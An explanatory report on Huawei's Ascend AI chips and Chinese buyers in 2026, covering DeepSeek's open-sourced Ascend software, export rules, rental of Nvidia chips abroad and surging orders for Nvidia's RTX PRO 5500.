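- DeepGEMM speeds up matrix multiplication.
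- DeepEP moves data between large numbers of chips.
- FlashMLA speeds up the processing of long texts by having the model attend to only part of the text.
- TileKernels and DeepSelect handle routine calculations and data selection.

TileLang matters most for training. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's training operations in it, and first showed that the approach worked on Nvidia chips. According to *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026), DeepSeek now has a fast Ascend version of every TileLang operation it uses in training. This removes one obstacle to moving training to Ascend. DeepSeek also said that several of the tools came close to the hardware's limits in key tests, and that Huawei had helped throughout. The two companies jointly developed a 128-chip supernode based on the Ascend 950.

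On 1 December DeepSeek followed with DeepInfer, the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours of live traffic, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of them, so the short wait is weak evidence of how fast the chips handle new text.

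The generation speed is far above the 40 tokens a second that a single 950DT could manage if it had to read 100 GB of weights per token. V4.1 Flash's predecessor uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so the chips have much less to read.

DeepInfer shows that Ascend can support a large commercial service. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, quotes an analyst who expects it to save smaller companies much of the cost of adapting models. Those savings will be largest for companies that use DeepSeek's models, because the released code supports V4.1 Flash. A company with a different model design can reuse some of the parts but must write the others itself.

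### Open source code and a closer fit with CUDA

Huawei began opening CANN's source code in August 2025. This partly addresses the complaint one of its researchers made a year earlier, because customers' engineers can now trace an error through the code and fix it without waiting for Huawei. But they still need the skill to do so, and open code does not make the chips more stable. Yu was still running into faults in CANN in July 2026.

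Porting models to the 950PR is also easier than porting them to the 910C because the 950PR works better with CUDA software, according to Reuters' sources, who spoke after customers had tested the chip. Developers still have to rewrite some code because the 950PR cannot run compiled CUDA kernels.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested the 950PR and concluded that Huawei's software ecosystem was "already mature and well developed". Their verdict is much more favourable than Yu's three months earlier, partly because Yu used older chips and a general-purpose plugin, while Shan and Patel looked at a new chip and software DeepSeek had written for it with Huawei's help. A company's experience of Ascend in 2026 may therefore depend heavily on how many skilled kernel programmers it has.

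### The cost of moving training

Even so, most leading Chinese labs still train on Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post examined the reasons in August 2026, and one researcher estimated that moving to Ascend could add at least 50 per cent to a project's time and cost, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026).

The figure is one person's estimate of what it takes an established lab to switch. It does not compare the speed of the chips. A new lab that started on Ascend would have less to rebuild. Switching may get easier as AI models write more of the kernels. McMahon suggested this in 2025 as a way for Huawei to catch up.

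Some companies have already trained large models on Chinese chips. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, trained a 285-billion-parameter model entirely on 8,192 910Cs, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The cluster's peak speed equals that of about 6,600 H100s. China Telecom used MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch, and changed the model's design to suit Ascend, whose vector units are relatively weak. Changes to the model and the training system together raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent.

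This approach avoids some of the problems of porting, but it ties the model more closely to Huawei's chips. Chi and Xu also report that ByteDance pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and that the delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 such chips. They do not name the chips' makers, so neither model is clear evidence of training on Ascend.

DeepSeek plans to try training on Ascend chips again with its next model, V5, according to a Chinese newspaper report summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) says in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DTs it was ordering. Either DeepSeek changed its plans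 after finishing its Ascend tools, or one group of sources was wrong.

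## Why large buyers hold back

### Buying from a competitor

Huawei competes for cloud customers with Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. In the first quarter of 2025, Alibaba had 33 per cent of mainland China's cloud infrastructure market, Huawei 18 per cent and Tencent 10 per cent, according to the research firm Canalys. DeepSeek, which works closely with Huawei, sells access to its models but does not run a general cloud business.

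Huawei runs its own cloud business, so a cloud company that buys Ascend chips is paying a competitor and then relying on it for repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. This matters most during a shortage, because Huawei decides how many chips to sell and how many to keep for its own cloud. The engineers Huawei sends to customers may also learn a lot about what those customers are building.

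There is little direct evidence that rivalry with Huawei's cloud business puts buyers off. In 2024 the South China Morning Post cited a server company employee who said that firms buying Ascend chips might also need Huawei's networking and storage products, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Begins Sampling of Ascend 910C to Rival NVIDIA*. The newspaper thought this might make some of them hesitate. But the source was one person, who was talking about having to buy a bundle of products, not about Huawei's cloud. The argument about rivalry is inferred from the companies' market positions.

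Competitors buy from each other when they need to. Tencent rents computing power from Oracle, a rival cloud provider. According to Huxiu, several news outlets reported in April 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had paid deposits for Huawei's new chips. Huawei was competing with them at least as much then as it had a year earlier. Rivalry probably better explains why these companies spread their orders among several suppliers than why they bought so few Ascend chips in 2025.

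### The Information's report of June 2025

In 2024 ByteDance, Baidu and the state-owned operator China Mobile were in early talks to buy the 910C, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by TrendForce. By June 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had still not placed significant orders for Ascend chips, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China* (2025). Employees at several leading companies told The Information that Huawei was struggling to win over the largest buyers.

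ByteDance reportedly ordered 100,000 910B chips in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with "no significant orders," so The Information's sources may have been thinking only of the newer 910C.

The 910C overheated in tests at companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. Operators usually deal with heat by slowing the chips down or improving the cooling, both of which make each calculation more expensive. The summary does not include the number of chips that overheated or their load, so the problem could have been a design fault or a few badly cooled servers.

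Switching to Huawei's chips would also have required the companies to adapt their software, redesign their data centres and change how their engineers worked. Executives said Huawei would have to adapt to their platforms for them to switch on a large scale. According to *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China*, the CloudMatrix 384 also used a lot of power and had no built-in support for FP8, a format that modern training relies on.

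Some of these complaints are now out of date. The 950 supports FP8, and customers' tests of the 950PR reportedly went well. Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at Bernstein, told The Information that if DeepSeek used Ascend extensively for training, many open-source developers would be drawn to Huawei's platform. DeepSeek has since released its Ascend tools but has not yet trained a leading model on the chips.

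Huawei did make meaningful sales to state-owned companies and local governments in this period. These buyers had stronger political reasons to choose Chinese chips, and many probably had less Nvidia code to replace.

### The US warning about using Ascend

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance on three Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. The bureau said Huawei had probably designed them with American software or technology, or had them made with American equipment, without the necessary licence. A US rule called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know was involved in a breach of US export rules, and after the guidance a buyer would have found it hard to claim not to know.

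The department had at first gone further, announcing that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke US export rules, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risks. The possible penalties were still serious, and at least one Chinese data-centre company cancelled a tentative order for Huawei hardware, according to *Huawei struggles to break Nvidia's AI chip grip in China*.

China's commerce ministry responded on 21 May that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking Chinese law. A company that turned down Ascend chips because of the US guidance therefore had good reason not to say so, which makes it hard to tell how many other orders the guidance stopped.

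The risk was greatest for companies with business in the United States, and much lower for local governments in China. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, ByteDance had TikTok to protect, and both ByteDance and Tencent later needed American licences to buy Nvidia's H200.

Fear of US penalties has not permanently deterred the large companies. ByteDance planned its $5.6 billion Ascend purchase less than a year after the guidance. The guidance does not name the 950, which Huawei had not yet released, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

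### The buyers' own chips and other Chinese suppliers

Alibaba has the largest in-house alternative to Ascend. Its chip subsidiary, T-Head, had delivered 470,000 AI chips by March 2026, according to company figures cited by Huxiu. Alibaba uses them to train and run its Qwen models and rents them to cloud customers. The total covers several years, but it is more than half of the 800,000 Ascend units that Epoch AI estimates Huawei made in 2025. Alibaba therefore needs Ascend less than a company without its own chips does, and using T-Head chips keeps money and experience within the group.

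Baidu has made a similar choice. In April 2025 it announced a cluster of 30,000 of its third-generation Kunlun chips, nearly 19 times the number of Ascend chips it had ordered in 2023. Tencent relies more on an outside supplier, the Shanghai company Enflame, in which it owns a stake. Tencent-related business brought in about 84 per cent of Enflame's revenue in 2025, according to share-offering documents that Huxiu cites.

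ByteDance buys chips from several companies. It bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, and Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it also accounted for more than half of the orders at Cambricon, a larger Chinese chip designer. ByteDance is also developing its own chip. Reuters' sources said in February 2026 that it hoped to make at least 100,000 of these inference chips that year and was discussing production with Samsung. ByteDance called the information about its chip project inaccurate.

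Unlike Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu, Cambricon and Iluvatar do not compete with ByteDance's cloud business. But changing suppliers does not solve the shortage for a buyer. China has too few factories and too little equipment to mass-produce advanced AI chips, as 정 explains in *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (2026). This limits every company that has its chips made there. Each new design also needs its own software, so a company that splits its orders among four makers may have to port its models four times.

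### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Renting lets a Chinese company use Nvidia's best chips without importing them. ByteDance is the main tenant of a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, whose first phase opened in October 2022. According to Huxiu, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware was expected to cost more than $2.5 billion.

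Nvidia rates the B200 at 9,000 TFLOPS at FP4, 4.5 times the speed of an Ascend 950. On that measure, 36,000 B200s equal about 162,000 Ascend 950s, slightly more than DeepSeek's order. The B200s also run ByteDance's existing CUDA code. Their speed and compatibility made renting abroad far more attractive than moving to Ascend, particularly for training.

Smaller developers rent chips too. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, can use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through channels in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Huxiu.

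In November 2026 the US government moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was meant to bring remote use into line with the limits on physical shipments. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

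The rule's separate licence requirement for five countries covers Brazil and Malaysia, where ByteDance is expanding. ByteDance's large data centre in Brazil is due to open partially in the third quarter of 2027. American companies that meet certain conditions are exempt from this requirement. The exemption may not protect Tencent's lease with Oracle, because the rule on data centres serving Chinese companies could still apply.

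Morrison Foerster reports that the rule took effect on 19 November, but according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), the data centres have 90 days, which would run until mid-February 2027. Both could be right if the data-centre provision takes effect later than the rest.

Nvidia had reportedly begun to restrict rentals before the rule. Its overseas cloud partners had to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

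### Pressure from Beijing

Chinese officials have pushed companies towards domestic chips. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had summoned companies including Tencent and ByteDance and asked why they were buying Nvidia's H20 when Chinese chips were available. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

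The second measure gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which helps explain why state-backed customers bought Ascend first. It does not cover data centres that private companies pay for themselves. The government can hold back chip imports for those, as it has with the H200, but a company that cannot import Nvidia chips can still avoid Huawei by buying from Cambricon, using its own chips or renting computing power abroad.

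The government has also relaxed its position. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards they planned to buy, and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which cited two sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it. Officials may have accepted that Chinese chipmakers could not meet demand and decided that a workstation card threatened those chipmakers less than the H200 did.

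### The rush for the RTX PRO 5500

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent wanted the three million Nvidia cards they had ordered by October mainly for inference, according to Stan. They wanted Huawei's 950PR for the same purpose. The Nvidia card cost about $11,400, roughly 65 per cent more than a 950PR had in March, and has less memory, 84 GB compared with 128 GB.

Many more orders came from other Chinese companies, and the estimates changed quickly:

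| Report | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, 20 October 2026 | More than 6 million | 5 to 10 per cent of the cards requested; at most 3 million made worldwide in 2027 |
| Bloomberg, 4 November 2026 | About 6 million | Tens of thousands within four months; about 700,000 by the end of 2027 |
| The Information, 2 December 2026 | More than 10 million | 6 million made over one to two years |

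Europa Press' *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) reports the Bloomberg figures. Its sources expected Nvidia to deliver several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands more around February, together about 1 per cent of the orders. The 700,000 cards expected by the end of 2027 would still be fewer than the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned to ship in 2026 alone.

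These orders almost certainly exceed what the companies would buy. Ten million cards at about $11,000 each would cost $110 billion, roughly nine times Huawei's forecast AI chip revenue for 2026. Orders also rose by more than half after Nvidia warned that it could fill only a small part of them, which suggests that buyers were padding their requests.

Weimob, which provides software and marketing services to merchants, plans to buy about 5,000 of the cards and rent out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

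The higher price suggests a preference for Nvidia. The companies are probably paying part of the premium to avoid porting their software, which already runs on Nvidia's cards. The cards are also more versatile than the companies originally planned for. According to 정, early tests by ByteDance and others showed that large numbers of them, linked together, could pre-train small models.

But a preference for Nvidia cannot explain why demand grew so much in a year. In 2025 Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance. According to Stan, they were hoping that Washington would allow stronger chips. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) says they thought the card too expensive for its performance. China's internet regulator also told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering it, the Financial Times reported in September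 2025.

By October 2026 Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 6000D, and its price in China had reportedly doubled. Stronger Nvidia chips had mostly failed to arrive, and computing power was still scarce. In September Eric Xu said Huawei was limiting Ascend sales abroad because the chips were so scarce. If the large companies had been avoiding Ascend, Huawei should have had chips to spare. The size of the RTX orders is therefore better evidence of a general shortage than of a rejection of Ascend.

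Since the November rental rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have been moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Tencent is considering moving as much as half, according to *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Shift 2027 Nvidia Budgets to Homegrown Chips* (Faisal, 2026). None of the three had settled on an amount by early December, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.
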